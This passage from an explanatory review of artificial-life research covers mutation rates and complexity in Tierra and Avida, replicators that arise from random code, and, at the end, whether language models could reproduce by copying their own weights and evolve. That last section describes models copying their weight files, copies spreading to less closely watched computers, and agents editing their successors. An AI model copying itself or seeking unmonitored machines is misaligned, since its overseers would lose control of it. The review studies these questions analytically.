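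At that rate, fewer than 1% of offspring are exact copies. By the simple formula, an organism would have to be more than 100 times as fast as its mutants to persist. Seven functions are enough to multiply speed by 128, and many mutations are harmless or destroy only one function. Populations could therefore adapt at a mutation rate that would have ruined a Tierran genome with a single task.

Clune and colleagues then made the mutation rate heritable. Each offspring had a 50% chance of getting a slightly different rate from its parent's. The rate started at 10 in 50 populations and at 0.001 in another 50. In both sets, it ended up at less than a hundredth of the best rate. The populations that started at 10 passed through the best rate on the way down.

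In the long run, populations whose mutation rates evolved became much less fit than those held at a rate of 4.6. The populations held at 4.6 reached a fitness about 48 doublings above the ancestor's, compared with about 15 doublings for those whose rates evolved from 10 and about 4 for those that started at 0.001.

To find out why, Clune and colleagues ran contests between organisms that were identical except for their mutation rates. Organisms with no mutation drove those with the best long-term rate extinct in all 50 contests, each time in fewer than 40 generations. Organisms with rates of 1.0 and 2.2 also beat those with a rate of 4.6 every time, within 800 generations. The competitors had the same σ in the formula, and the one with the higher Q won.

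Accurate copying helps a lineage immediately because more of its next offspring work, while mutation helps only if a useful change turns up, and by then a more accurate lineage may have taken over. The fixed-rate runs show the same conflict. The lowest mutation rate gave the highest fitness for the first 50 generations, and the rate of 4.6 gave the highest fitness only after about 230 generations.

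How long a lineage has to wait for a better genotype depends on the fitness landscape. If every step towards that genotype is an improvement, useful mutations are common and the wait is short. If the intermediate steps are harmful, as some were on the way to EQU, the lineage may have to wait for several mutations to occur together or in quick succession. Clune and colleagues call a landscape with such harmful intermediate steps rugged.

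They tested this explanation with a much simpler set-up, in which the system copied genomes of ten sites and fitness depended only on how many sites held a particular instruction. The environment switched every 300 generations between favouring and penalising that instruction, so populations always had something to adapt to. Populations evolved close to the best mutation rate when there was no fitness valley or only a narrow one, but evolved rates far too low when the valleys were wider.

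In one wide-valley landscape, the best rate was 0.24 mutations per genome. Lineages with that rate competed for 300 generations against lineages with a rate of 0.06, and the low-rate lineage took over in 24 of 250 contests. When the researchers started one high-rate organism on the far side of the valley, so that its lineage didn't have to wait to cross, the low-rate lineage never won.

A success rate of about one in ten is low, but the main runs included 50 changes of season, and each gave lineages with low mutation rates another chance. Every drop in the mutation rate also makes the next useful mutation rarer, which lengthens the wait for it and gives still lower rates a better chance to spread.

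Clune and colleagues report that mutation rates also evolved too low with other ancestors, other sets of rewards and changing environments, though they did not publish those data. Their conditions should, if anything, have favored high rates, because the organisms were asexual. A useful mutation therefore stayed with the high mutation rate that had produced it, whereas sex would soon have separated them.

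However, accurate copying took these organisms no extra time or energy, which favored lower mutation rates. In living things, checking and repairing copies can take both, which should keep mutation rates higher. Clune and colleagues expect those rates to come close to the best long-term rate only by luck. They suggest that engineers who use evolution to solve complex problems will often do better with a high fixed mutation rate than with one that evolves, although the right value depends on the problem.

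## Did complexity keep growing?

Mutation lets a population adapt, but it doesn't guarantee that organisms will become more complex or keep finding new ways to live. Ray and many later artificial-life researchers hoped for open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and more complex adaptations indefinitely. Life on Earth seems to have done this for billions of years. Tierra and Avida produced a rich variety of organisms at first, but later produced little that was new. How far they fell short of open-ended evolution depends on what one counts.

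### Four things that can grow separately

Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, notes that most people equate open-ended evolution with growing complexity, although the two seem to be different. A system might keep producing new organisms that are no more complex than the old ones. He expects a system stuck at low complexity would soon run out of new forms, but he doesn't claim to have shown this. Genome length and the number of types are easier to measure than complexity, but they are weaker measures of adaptation.

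| What might grow | How to measure it | Weakness of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Genome length | Number of instructions | Filler counts as much as working code |
| Number of types | Genotypes or genome lengths present | Harmless variants count as new types |
| Complexity of functions | Fewest `nand` operations needed for the hardest function, or the number of instructions that have to be right | Depends on which functions or behaviours the researcher distinguishes |
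| Supply of new adaptations | How long new types survive, compared with types in a run with random selection | A simple organism can survive for a long time |

Genome length and the number of genotypes can both grow without any new functions appearing. When an Avida organism copies its genome twice into one offspring, the offspring's genome is twice as long but performs no new function. A mutation in filler code creates a new genotype that behaves exactly like the old one.

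### Two days of evolution in Tierra

By 1991 Ray's longest run had reached 2.86 billion instructions, which took about two days on the larger computers he used. He set the scheduler to give each organism processor time in proportion to its length, and he let organisms search up to 10,000 instructions away for a matching template. Large organisms could then evolve if size helped them.

In Ray's several long runs, organisms with lengths in the 80s dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Then, within 1 or 2 million instructions, organisms with lengths of about 400 to 800 took over. Long periods in which one or two lengths dominated alternated with chaotic spells in which none did. Ray compared this pattern to punctuated equilibrium, Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould's term for long periods of little change in the fossil record broken by short bursts. Apart from the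 communities that died soon after reaching lengths of 700 to 1,400, no community had moved on to a substantially different range of sizes.

Ray doesn't explain the sudden jump. It took 1 to 2 million instructions, which at the ancestor's speed is only three to seven rounds of reproduction, too few for a rare genome to take over by luck. The longer organisms probably had a large advantage. They may have gained it as 72etq did, by getting extra processor time for memory they didn't fill. Some of the growth may therefore have been empty space.

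The run in which genomes passed 23,000 instructions is even harder to interpret as adaptation, because Ray was selecting for length. If he used his usual soup of 60,000 instructions, it could hold at most two organisms that long.

The number of types also grew. Within the first 100 million instructions, a soup typically reached about a dozen lengths at once, and the mix kept changing. One run of 526 million instructions produced 366 different lengths, and another of 2.56 billion produced 1,180. That is about 0.70 new lengths per million instructions in the shorter run and 0.46 in the longer one. New lengths may have become rarer with time, but two runs with possibly different settings are weak evidence of a trend. Only about a quarter to a third of the lengths in these runs reached a population of five.

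In 1991 Ray described his communities as "exhibiting open-ended evolution by natural selection", though he thought they fell far short of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal groups he hoped to parallel. His case rested mainly on parasites, hyperparasites and cheats. Each new way of exploiting other organisms changes what those organisms need to survive, so he expected adaptation to keep creating opportunities for more adaptation. He also pointed out that instruction sets like Tierra's can carry out any computation, and inferred that evolving machine code should be able to reach any level of complexity. But the right program can exist without a series of useful mutations that leads to it. In Avida, no population evolved EQU when simpler functions went unrewarded.

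### How much of a genome matters?

In *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (2000), Adami, Ofria and Collier proposed measuring complexity as the information a genome holds about its environment, which leaves out filler. A site in the genome holds the most information when only one instruction works there, because selection preserves that instruction. It holds none when every instruction works equally well, because mutation then scrambles the site.

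Their version of Avida's language had 28 instructions. Let N be the number of these that would work at a given site, including the one already there. The site's entropy, which measures how freely it can vary, is H = log₂₈ N. The complexity of a genome with L instructions is

C = L − (sum of H over all sites)

For example, suppose a genome has four sites at which 1, 2, 14 and 28 instructions would work. Their entropies are 0, 0.21, 0.79 and 1, which add up to 2, so the complexity is 4 − 2 = 2 instructions. This sum ignores interactions between sites, such as two instructions that back each other up. Adami and colleagues corrected for these interactions when they compared individual genomes.

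Complexity in this sense depends on where an organism lives. By one account, *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that causes a respiratory illness, has a complexity of just under a million DNA bases in its host's nasal passages and close to zero almost everywhere else, because it can't survive there.

They tested the measure on 3,600 Avida organisms with genomes fixed at 100 instructions. Complexity rose by about six instructions between two genomes that dominated the population 203 generations apart. It kept rising over the whole run, except for a dip after each takeover by a new genotype. Just after a takeover, nearly all organisms were recent copies of one genome, so even their filler instructions were identical and looked important. This made the estimate too high at first, and it fell as mutations accumulated in the filler.

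Adami and colleagues argue that complexity must increase in a large, asexual population with a fixed genome length and a fixed environment, because selection removes mutants that have lost useful information and spreads those that have gained some. The argument seems to leave out mutations that raise fitness by making code unnecessary. If a shorter routine does the same job faster, it should spread, and the sites it no longer needs are free to vary. Adami and colleagues rule out such mutations by assuming that the population has reached equilibrium, but a population at equilibrium in that sense would have no useful mutations of any kind left to find.

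A quantity can keep increasing and still approach a limit. A genome of 100 instructions can't have a complexity above 100, and the environment may keep it below that. *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007) reports that in Avida populations with a single niche, complexity rises for a time, then levels off at the maximum information associated with that niche.

### Standish's measurements in Tierra

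Tierra's organisms run each other's code, so testing an organism alone can't show what a mutation does. Standish took the organisms from a run of six billion instructions, again with processor time proportional to length, and had them interact in pairs in a much faster simulator. He treated organisms as the same type if they behaved identically in all these encounters, which left 26 types. For each, he estimated how many other genomes would behave the same way, mostly by trying one or two mutations at a time. The fewer such genomes there are, the higher the complexity. The calculation took nearly eight years of processor time, spread over many processors.

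| Organism | First appeared (million instructions) | Length | Estimated complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80aaa, the ancestor | 0 | 80 | 70 |
| 45aaa, the parasite | 2 | 45 | 37 |
| 157aaa | 66 | 157 | 63 |
| 236aaa | 359 | 236 | 64 |
| 194aag | 2,461 | 194 | 43 |
| 397aab | 3,321 | 397 | 34 |
| 38aep | 5,104 | 38 | 26 |

Organisms reached a length of 526 instructions within the first 1.4 billion instructions of the run, but Standish saw no sign that complexity increased, and his figures suggest that it fell. None of the other 25 types was more complex than the ancestor, and the nine that first appeared after 2.4 billion instructions all had complexities between 26 and 44.

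An organism with a lower score could be just as well adapted. Ray's ancestor was wasteful, and a program scores lower if it does the same work with fewer instructions or uses a neighbour's code. But the figures show that length was a poor guide to complexity in this run. Standish could detect a function for only about 9% of the instructions in 397aab.

This was one run, and Standish says it was not especially long. He suggests that useful code might take much longer to build up in the filler. His pairwise tests could also miss behaviour that requires three organisms, although he argues that even social hyperparasites leave traces when tested in pairs. Despite these limits, his measurements are the most direct evidence that Tierra's longer genomes do not show a growth in complexity.

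### Counting adaptations that last

A population might still keep adapting without any rise in the complexity of its organisms. Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, proposed a way to detect this, which they and their colleagues later simplified. Each type has a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the type exists. If aᵢ is the counter of type i, and D is the number of types present (the diversity), then

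total activity A = sum of aᵢ over the types present

mean activity = A / D

If three genotypes are present and have existed for 10, 50 and 240 steps, total activity is 300 and mean activity is 100. The researchers use this measure because useful innovations tend to persist. A type can also persist by luck, so they compare each run with a neutral one, which has matching rates of reproduction and mutation but picks at random which organisms reproduce and die. They count only activity above the neutral run's level as evidence of adaptation.

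Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, compared two artificial systems, Evita and Bugs, with the fossil record. In Evita, self-copying programs live on a grid, as in Avida, and can't run each other's code. In Bugs, simple agents move around looking for resources. The fossil data came from two databases of when families of organisms appeared and disappeared, one with 7,111 families and the other with 3,358 families of marine animals.

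Total activity and diversity in the fossil record grew faster than linearly over time. Neither Evita nor Bugs had a long-term trend. Most of Evita's improvements in copying speed came at the very beginning, and after that the population mainly drifted among genotypes that reproduced equally well.

This comparison doesn't directly refute Ray, because Evita leaves out parasites and everything else his claim relied on. Bedau and colleagues expected Tierra to behave the same way but did not measure it. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998), Bedau, Snyder and Packard partly filled this gap with Echo, a model by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and exchange genetic material. They sorted the results into three classes. "New activity" in the table reflects types that have just survived long enough to suggest that they are useful.

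| Adaptive activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Neutral runs; Echo with extreme mutation rates or very few interactions |
| Bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation rates and frequent interactions |
| Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | Fossil record |

Echo's diversity stayed bounded at every setting tested, so letting organisms interact isn't enough by itself to make diversity grow without bound. However, the definition of "unbounded" used in these tests is strict. A quantity qualifies only if its highest value so far, divided by the elapsed time, doesn't approach zero in the long run. Diversity that kept growing forever as the logarithm of time would therefore count as bounded.

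The fossil evidence has weaknesses too. Recent fossils are more plentiful, which makes diversity seem to rise towards the present. Life on Earth has no neutral run for comparison, so the researchers assume that any family that left fossils was well adapted. They also compare families, which can each contain many species, with single genotypes in a computer. The overall shapes of the curves can be usefully compared, but differences in the numbers mean little.

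### Network Tierra

Ray next tried Network Tierra, the version that ran across real computers. He hoped that the varying conditions on a network would provide a richer environment than a uniform soup. He also made the organisms multi-celled. *Evolution of Complexity*, a description of the project, says that the richest evolution in Earth's history seems to have come with the transition from single-celled to multi-celled life. Each cell in the software was a thread, one of several processes running the same program at once.

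In experiments that began in 1994, Tierran organisms started with two threads that each copied half of the genome, and they evolved more threads, up to the maximum the system allowed. The extra threads made copying faster but did no new kind of work. Network Tierra therefore started with organisms whose threads ran different parts of the code. *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (Ray and Hart, 1999) describes an initial organism that developed into ten cells, two for reproduction and eight for sensing. The sensory cells collected data on network conditions, which the organism could use to look for spare processor time.

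According to Standish, Ray's team got organisms to remain multicellular despite mutations, but had not achieved the growth in complexity they wanted. The experiment shows that selection can preserve a division of labour, but it doesn't show that evolution would have produced one, because Ray had designed it. Standish was also unsure whether his measure of complexity could be applied to these organisms.

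### Parasites that evolved along with their hosts

Avida later provided a much better controlled test of Ray's idea that organisms drive each other's evolution. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) let hosts obtain a single resource by performing any of the nine logic functions from the EQU experiment. Hard functions earned no more than easy ones. A parasite could infect a host only if the two shared at least one function, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time. A host could therefore escape by switching to a function that the local parasites lacked.

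Zaman and colleagues ran 50 populations of hosts with parasites and 50 without, for 500,000 updates, or about 7,900 generations at the first host's replication speed. Hosts and parasites both started with only one logic function, NOT. The researchers scored each host by the number of `nand` operations its hardest function required, from one for NOT to five for EQU. They also ran several controls.

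| Treatment | Average complexity of hosts |
|---|---|
| No parasites | Lowest; EQU evolved in 0 of 50 populations |
| Coevolving parasites | Highest; EQU evolved in 17 of 50 |
| Parasites removed halfway | Between the two |
| Parasites fixed in the mixture present halfway through an earlier run | Between the two |
| Parasites changing as they had in an earlier run | Between the two |
| One resistant host and one new parasite selected in turn | About the same as without parasites |

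Complexity rose slightly even without parasites. A host had to perform at least one function to reproduce, and the simplest was NOT. If a host performed only NOT, any random change that left it able to reproduce could only keep its complexity the same or raise it.

Harder functions didn't protect hosts any better, since a parasite with EQU could infect a host with EQU as easily as one with NOT could infect a host with NOT. Zaman and colleagues found that hosts kept evolving new functions, instead of switching back and forth between two easy ones, because parasites often performed four or five functions while most hosts performed one. Parasites could still infect types of host that had become rare, so hosts gained little by returning to a function they had abandoned. They had to find new ones, most of which were harder.

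The experiment that selected one host and one parasite at a time supports this explanation. It removed the variety of hosts that made it useful for parasites to keep their old functions, and the effect on complexity disappeared. The test with replayed parasites is harder to interpret because the hosts wiped out the parasites in 30 of those populations, compared with 12 under normal coevolution. The hosts' lower complexity may partly reflect how long they lived without parasites, as well as the parasites' inability to respond to them.

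Zaman and colleagues also started populations with hosts and parasites that could perform only EQU. Complexity fell as hosts escaped the parasites by switching to easier functions, then levelled off, apparently at the same average as in the runs that started from NOT. Coevolution therefore raised the level at which complexity settled, but did not keep it growing. Complexity also had little room to grow, because the researchers had supplied only nine functions, none of which needed more than five `nand` operations.

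Coevolution also affected evolvability, here meaning how easily mutations produce a useful change. The researchers tested every possible change to a single instruction in the most common host genotype of each population. Mutations that swapped one function for another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. When the researchers compared hosts that performed exactly the same functions, the swaps were less common, but the difference persisted.

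Lineages that could switch in one step were more likely to escape and leave descendants, so this could happen without any host anticipating future parasites. In the experiments by Clune and colleagues, selection lowered mutation rates so far that long-term adaptation suffered. Zaman and colleagues fixed the mutation rate per instruction, and their hosts instead evolved genomes in which the same mutations did more useful things. Parasites also kept separate host lineages alive. The last common ancestor of all surviving hosts typically lived 3% of the way through runs with parasites and 70% of the way through runs without them.

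### Why did evolution stall?

A poor environment is the best-supported explanation for why complexity stops growing. Once organisms copy themselves efficiently and perform every rewarded function, they have little left to adapt to. Standish notes that complexity increased in Avida when researchers added a series of arithmetic tasks. But researchers have to supply those tasks, so the growth stops once organisms can perform them all.

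Bedau and colleagues think that life on Earth avoids this limit because organisms create niches for other organisms, which then create more. Taylor similarly argues in *Creativity in Evolution* that designers of systems like Tierra need to consider the environment and how individuals interact, as well as the individuals themselves. The coevolution experiment supports part of this, because parasites made it useful for hosts to perform functions that had brought no extra reward. It didn't test whether organisms can keep creating niches, since neither hosts nor parasites could add a new resource or a tenth function. A stronger test would let organisms produce things that others could use, and check whether new types still appeared after the original resources were fully exploited.

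Small populations may also have contributed. Ray's usual soup has room for only about 57 organisms of 526 instructions, too few to find many rare mutations. Bedau and colleagues doubted that more space or time would change the overall pattern. They said that adding resources to their models hadn't seemed to change it, but gave no figures. They also noticed that activity in the fossil record resembles the early part of a Bugs run, before activity levels off. Life on Earth may simply be further from its limits. Running the same system at several very different sizes would show whether a larger population only delays the plateau or removes it.

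There is less evidence on whether the instruction set limited complexity. Tierra's language can express any computation, but it may make complex programs very hard to reach by small steps. To test this, researchers would have to change the language while keeping the population and environment the same. Network Tierra wasn't such a test, because Ray changed the environment and the structure of the organisms at the same time.

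Tierra may also have lacked new levels of organisation. *Digital-Organic Analogies*, a page on the thinking behind Network Tierra, says that most of the growth in life's complexity came in a few major transitions, including the origins of chromosomes, sex, multicellular bodies and social groups. Network Tierra tested whether starting with one such level already in place would be enough for complexity to keep growing, and by Standish's account it was not. A system in which single-celled organisms evolved a division of labour on their own would be a better test of whether such transitions can drive further growth.

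Standish raises the possibility that nothing specific is missing from these systems. Intelligent observers can exist only where evolution has produced great complexity, so we can't infer from Earth's history how often that happens. Stalling may be the normal result, and life on Earth may be a rare exception. If so, even a well-designed system could stall in nearly every run, and researchers would need a very large number of runs to find one that didn't. Standish suggests an approach like this, using software to recognise complexity automatically because people couldn't inspect every run.

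## Can self-copying programs arise without a designed first copy?

Tierra and Avida both began with a self-copying program that a person had written. Other researchers have filled a virtual world with random code to see whether any of it would start copying itself.

### Coreworld and Amoeba

In 1953, long before Tierra, Nils Aall Barricelli placed numbers in a row of 512 cells and had each one copy itself to another cell, at a distance set by its own value. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups of numbers arose that could reproduce only together, along with parasites that needed such a group as a host. But Barricelli had built copying into the rules, so only the groups arose without design.

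Coreworld, from the late 1980s, used machine instructions instead of numbers. Steen Rasmussen and his colleagues filled a memory with random instructions and let them run. *Coreevolution*, by Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues, describes the result as cooperative structures, groups of instructions that supported one another.

Andrew Pargellis of Bell Labs then built Amoeba, a system modelled on Tierra that keeps refilling part of its memory with random sequences. *The spontaneous generation of digital "Life"* (Pargellis, 1996) reports programs that arose from these sequences and copied themselves. The instruction set was small, and as few as five instructions could be enough for a program to copy itself. A later version had 32 instructions, chosen so that a random program would need nine essential ones to copy itself. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000)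 reports colonies whose members had only seven essential instructions. They copied themselves by sharing instruction pointers with their neighbours, much as Tierra's social organisms relied on jumps into each other's code.

Replicators in Amoeba sometimes formed in stages rather than all at once by chance. Greenbaum and Pargellis (2017), in *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World*, found that some instructions first became more common than others. Short blocks of code then spread through memory, and some of these blocks combined into replicators.

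Self-copying programs can arise by chance if the language makes copying easy. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) describes a search through 3 billion random Avida programs of 8, 15 or 30 instructions, of which 170, or about one in 18 million, could copy themselves.

### Random programs joined in pairs

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that started with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The system, BFF, picks two programs at random, joins them into one 128-byte string and runs it from the beginning, up to a fixed number of steps. It then cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the population with any changes the code has made. The researchers did not score the programs or choose which ones survived.

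Only a few of the 256 possible byte values are instructions in BFF, and the system skips the rest. The instructions move two heads along the string, change a byte, copy a byte from one head to the other, or repeat a loop. If the heads are 64 places apart and a loop keeps copying a byte and moving both heads forward, the first program overwrites the second with a copy of itself. Both halves then contain the same code, and either can overwrite its next partner if it comes first in the pair.

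Replicators took over the population in 40% of runs within 16,000 epochs, each a round of about 65,000 interactions. The researchers detected a takeover by compressing the whole population, since thousands of copies of one program compress far better than random bytes.

The controls make it unlikely that such takeovers usually begin with a replicator that was in the starting population by chance or was produced by random mutation. Very short runs rarely ended in a takeover, even though a replicator present from the start would have had time to spread. Takeovers also occurred with mutation switched off, so the programs' changes to themselves and each other were enough.

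Replicators also arose in versions of the language Forth and on simulated Z80 and Intel 8080 processors. They did not arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even though a hand-written replicator works there.

### Does pairing help to find replicators?

*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, revised the earlier account. Compression reveals a replicator only once it has taken over, so the paper used a test that recognises individual replicators. The test joins a program to random bytes, runs the pair, moves the resulting copy to the front and repeats this five times. It runs several of these chains in parallel and checks whether most of the bytes come out the same.

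By this test, the first replicator appeared after 2.5 million interactions on average. That many interactions would take about 38 epochs in a population of the original size, yet most of the 2024 runs had no takeover in 16,000 epochs. The two experiments used different variants of BFF, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many replicators die out before they spread.

Knierim and colleagues then compared BFF with ways of producing programs that involve no interaction.

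| Source of the programs | Average number tested before a replicator appeared |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Programs interacting in BFF | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions BFF writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

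Adding the value 64 makes the two heads more likely to start exactly 64 places apart, so random sampling needs about one-fiftieth as many programs as BFF.

Knierim and colleagues conclude that pairing programs is not an unusually powerful way to search for replicators. Their figures support this, but the fastest methods rely on what they already knew about the language. Without that knowledge, random sampling took almost six times as many programs as BFF. The choice of bytes mattered just as much when the researchers mutated existing programs instead of drawing new ones. At a mutation rate of one byte in 200, they needed 1.9 million programs with the best mixture of bytes and 950 million when all bytes were equally likely.

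Interaction is still necessary for a takeover, because a program can't overwrite another without interacting with it. The researchers also cancelled interactions that combined pieces of copied code beyond a set limit. Replicators kept appearing but no longer took over, and they appeared more slowly at the strictest limits.

### Copying and problem-solving together

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) studied whether random programs could evolve to calculate polynomials as well as copy themselves. They started with 524,288 programs of 32 bytes each for a simulated Z80, a processor from the 1970s. They divided the programs among 32 niches, each with its own polynomial to calculate. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so the harder polynomials required loops.

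Before each possible interaction, the system tests a program on three inputs. If all three answers are right, the program's probability of interacting is 1 minus a penalty for the number of steps it used. Otherwise the probability is 0.3. Unlike Avida's rewards, which speed up a program that can already copy itself, right answers here only give a program another chance to run next to a partner. A program that solves its task but can't copy itself is soon overwritten by a neighbour's code.

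The first successful replicators were made of pairs of instructions, with each pair copying two bytes into the partner's memory. A full copy took 16 pairs, which filled all 32 bytes and left no room for calculation. As these replicators spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later, programs that used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, took over. They needed only a few bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks rose again.

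Mutations break the LDIR programs less often, so they also took over when there were no tasks, though more slowly. When the researchers disabled LDIR and its closest relatives, a longer copying loop evolved in its place. This loop consistently replaced the first replicators when there were tasks, but without tasks it had not finished replacing them after ten million epochs.

As in Ofria's experiment, some programs evolved to behave differently in the test than during interactions. The system put the test input in a register that it set to zero during interactions. In a minority of runs, programs halted early if the register was not zero, which saved steps in the test, and kept copying if it was zero. They still had to give the right answers, so the test still served its purpose.

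How well populations did on the harder tasks depended on the links between niches. Programs normally interacted with their neighbours, but 5% of pairings drew a partner from the whole population. Without these wider pairings, populations solved nothing harder than linear polynomials. With 50%, they did worse on the harder tasks than with 5%. The researchers also gave the entire population one task at a time, so 32 times as many programs worked on it. These populations solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks, and partial credit for nearly correct answers did not help.

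Links help because a program that solves an easy task can spread to another niche and evolve into a solution to a harder one, much as simpler functions led to EQU in Avida. To check this, the researchers traced the most common route between niches and had a new population work through the tasks in that order. This population did much better on quadratic and cubic polynomials than one that went from easier tasks to harder ones.

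Populations that had to evolve their own copying code solved fewer of the hard tasks than populations in a control where the system made exact copies, because the control programs could use all 32 bytes for calculation. However, Cicala and colleagues found that populations reached the same solutions by more varied routes when copying had to evolve.

### Stealing from a shared energy supply

*Tapes Together Strong* describes experiments in which programs could also steal energy from each other. The researchers again started with random 32-byte Z80 programs, this time 16,384 of them. Each program received 24 units of energy per round and used one for every instruction it ran. Both programs in a pair ran at once, and the one with more energy ran faster. A new instruction, STEAL, took energy from the other program, but the program that ran it received only 80% of what was taken.

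This table shows the energy a program gains in one encounter if copying takes 11 instructions and each theft takes 16 units.

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | 13 | −3 |
| Program steals | 25.8 | 9.8 |

A program gains more in an encounter by stealing its partner's energy, whatever the partner does. But two programs that steal from each other gain less than two that don't. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In standard models, stealing wins if partners meet at random and can't remember each other.

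Here, stealing persisted but stayed uncommon even with random partners, as long as every program received the same energy. When the researchers made STEAL easier to evolve and varied the amount stolen, thieves averaged between 7.5% and 31% of the population.

The researchers attribute this to the energy that theft destroys. Both programs need energy to run, so a thief may use up the supply before it finishes copying itself. But waste can't be the whole explanation, because thieves were about as common when they received 95% of the stolen energy as when they received 25%. Thefts of 64 units should also exhaust the supply sooner than thefts of 16, yet thieves were about as common with either amount.

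A simpler model suggests that timing matters too. When two programs meet, the one with more energy is more likely to copy itself over the other. Thieves take over, despite the waste, if this depends on energy after the encounter. Non-thieves take over if it depends on energy before the encounter, because stolen energy arrives too late to affect that round of copying. When the timing could also evolve, non-thieves took over if mutual theft reduced total energy or left it unchanged, and they kept a substantial share of the population even if mutual theft increased it.

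Other conditions changed the outcome in the full Z80 system. When some locations received much more energy than others, populations in which programs met random partners ended up as simple programs with little energy. Populations in which programs met only their neighbours did much better, probably because successful programs were surrounded by their own copies. Stealing spread through much of the population in one variant, where the program with more energy always ran first and each theft took a fixed amount.

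Programs also evolved to work together on a task. They could gain energy by adding a constant to their own input, or by adding their own input to their partner's (the joint sum). Both programs gained more if both did the joint sum, but a program gained the most by working alone while its partner did the joint sum. When free energy was scarce, most populations still evolved the joint sum. Success fell sharply when programs could not read their partner's input directly and had to evolve a way to pass it on.

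In most of these experiments, "cooperative" means only that a program does not steal energy while copying itself. Such a program still overwrites its partner's code, whereas Tierra's write protection prevented programs from overwriting each other.

Tierra's parasites wasted nothing that their hosts needed. The hyperparasites did steal processor time, but they received all the time they took. *Tapes Together Strong* leaves out theft in which nothing is lost, because the dilemma would then disappear. Its results therefore give no reason to expect that Tierra's parasites or hyperparasites would have limited themselves.

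Programs more like Tierra's hyperparasites did evolve when the researchers disabled STEAL and counted each instruction against the program whose memory it used. Some programs then sent their processors into the partner's memory and did their copying from there, so that the instructions counted against the partner.

### Why ordinary software is different

The replicators in these experiments could arise by chance partly because they were short. A particular sequence of four bytes has about one chance in 4.3 billion of appearing at a given place in random code, and each additional byte makes a sequence 256 times rarer. An efficient hand-written replicator in the energy experiments was 11 bytes long, and the odds of that particular sequence appearing are about one in 3 × 10^26. Many different sequences can copy themselves, so the odds of some replicator appearing are much better, but they still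 fall quickly as the necessary code gets longer.

Replicators can be this short because the virtual computer handles steps that they would otherwise need code for. Cicala and colleagues describe an LDIR replicator with only four essential bytes. It doesn't need to find its own beginning, because the system has already put that address in the right register. It doesn't set the number of bytes to copy either. The LDIR instruction keeps copying until it runs out of steps, which does no harm because addresses wrap around within the 64 bytes that the two programs share. On a real Z80 with 65,536 bytes of memory, the same code would overwrite all of them.

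The experiments also allow many attempts. In one run of a million epochs, Cicala and colleagues' programs interacted at least 40 billion times. The system ran all code, even broken code, and kept the results.

Ordinary computers lack these conditions. Small changes to their machine code usually break a program, and operating systems normally prevent one program from writing to another's memory. To copy itself, a program has to find its own code and ask the operating system to create a file or start a process, which takes a much longer sequence of exact steps. Nobody runs billions of random programs on an ordinary computer and saves whatever they leave behind, either.

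The fact that ordinary computers can carry out any computation doesn't guarantee that self-copying programs can arise on them. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) constructed a cellular automaton (a row of cells that change according to fixed local rules) that can also carry out any computation. Moving processors mark the cells they visit, and each one halts if it reaches a cell that another has marked. Cotler and colleagues proved that no active pattern in this automaton can keep multiplying, because the processors can't pass information to each other.

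Ordinary computers don't have that limitation, and self-copying programs such as the 1988 internet worm run on them, but people wrote those programs. The experiments with random code don't provide an estimate of how long a self-copying program would take to arise by chance on an ordinary computer. In SUBLEQ, none has arisen even in a population set up to produce them.

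## Can language models reproduce and evolve as digital organisms do?

A language model is far larger than the replicators that arose from random code. It consists of thousands to billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what it writes. Developers set the weights by training the model on text. If a computer carries out the commands a model writes, the model can copy its own weight file or write a program that builds and trains another model.

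In the single-author preprint *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) asked whether models that reproduce in such ways can also evolve. These methods of reproduction differ in what a copy inherits, where variation comes from and what resources each copy uses.

| Way of reproducing | What the copy inherits | Source of variation | Cost of a copy | Did it evolve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The weights, exactly | None | Copying a file | No |
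| Text as genome | A text that is both a program for building a model and that model's training data | Errors when the model writes out the text | Training a small model | Yes, in tiny models |
| Weights as genome | The weights, with random changes | A program that the weights produce | Copying a file | A little, then it stalled |
| Teaching | The text genome and part of the parent's abilities | Errors in writing and in learning | Days on a graphics processor | Too expensive to test |

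### Why exact copies don't evolve

A file copy normally contains no errors, so in the formula for copy fidelity, u = 0 and Q = 1 however long the genome is. Some copies of a model may end up on faster or less closely watched computers and leave more copies of themselves, but the new copies don't inherit what made them succeed, so the population can't adapt even if it grows.

Selection can still act on models that already differ. If copies of two models competed for the same computers, the model that copied itself more reliably could displace the other. Selection would then have no differences to act on unless new variants arose in some other way, for example if people retrained some of the copies or agents edited their successors.

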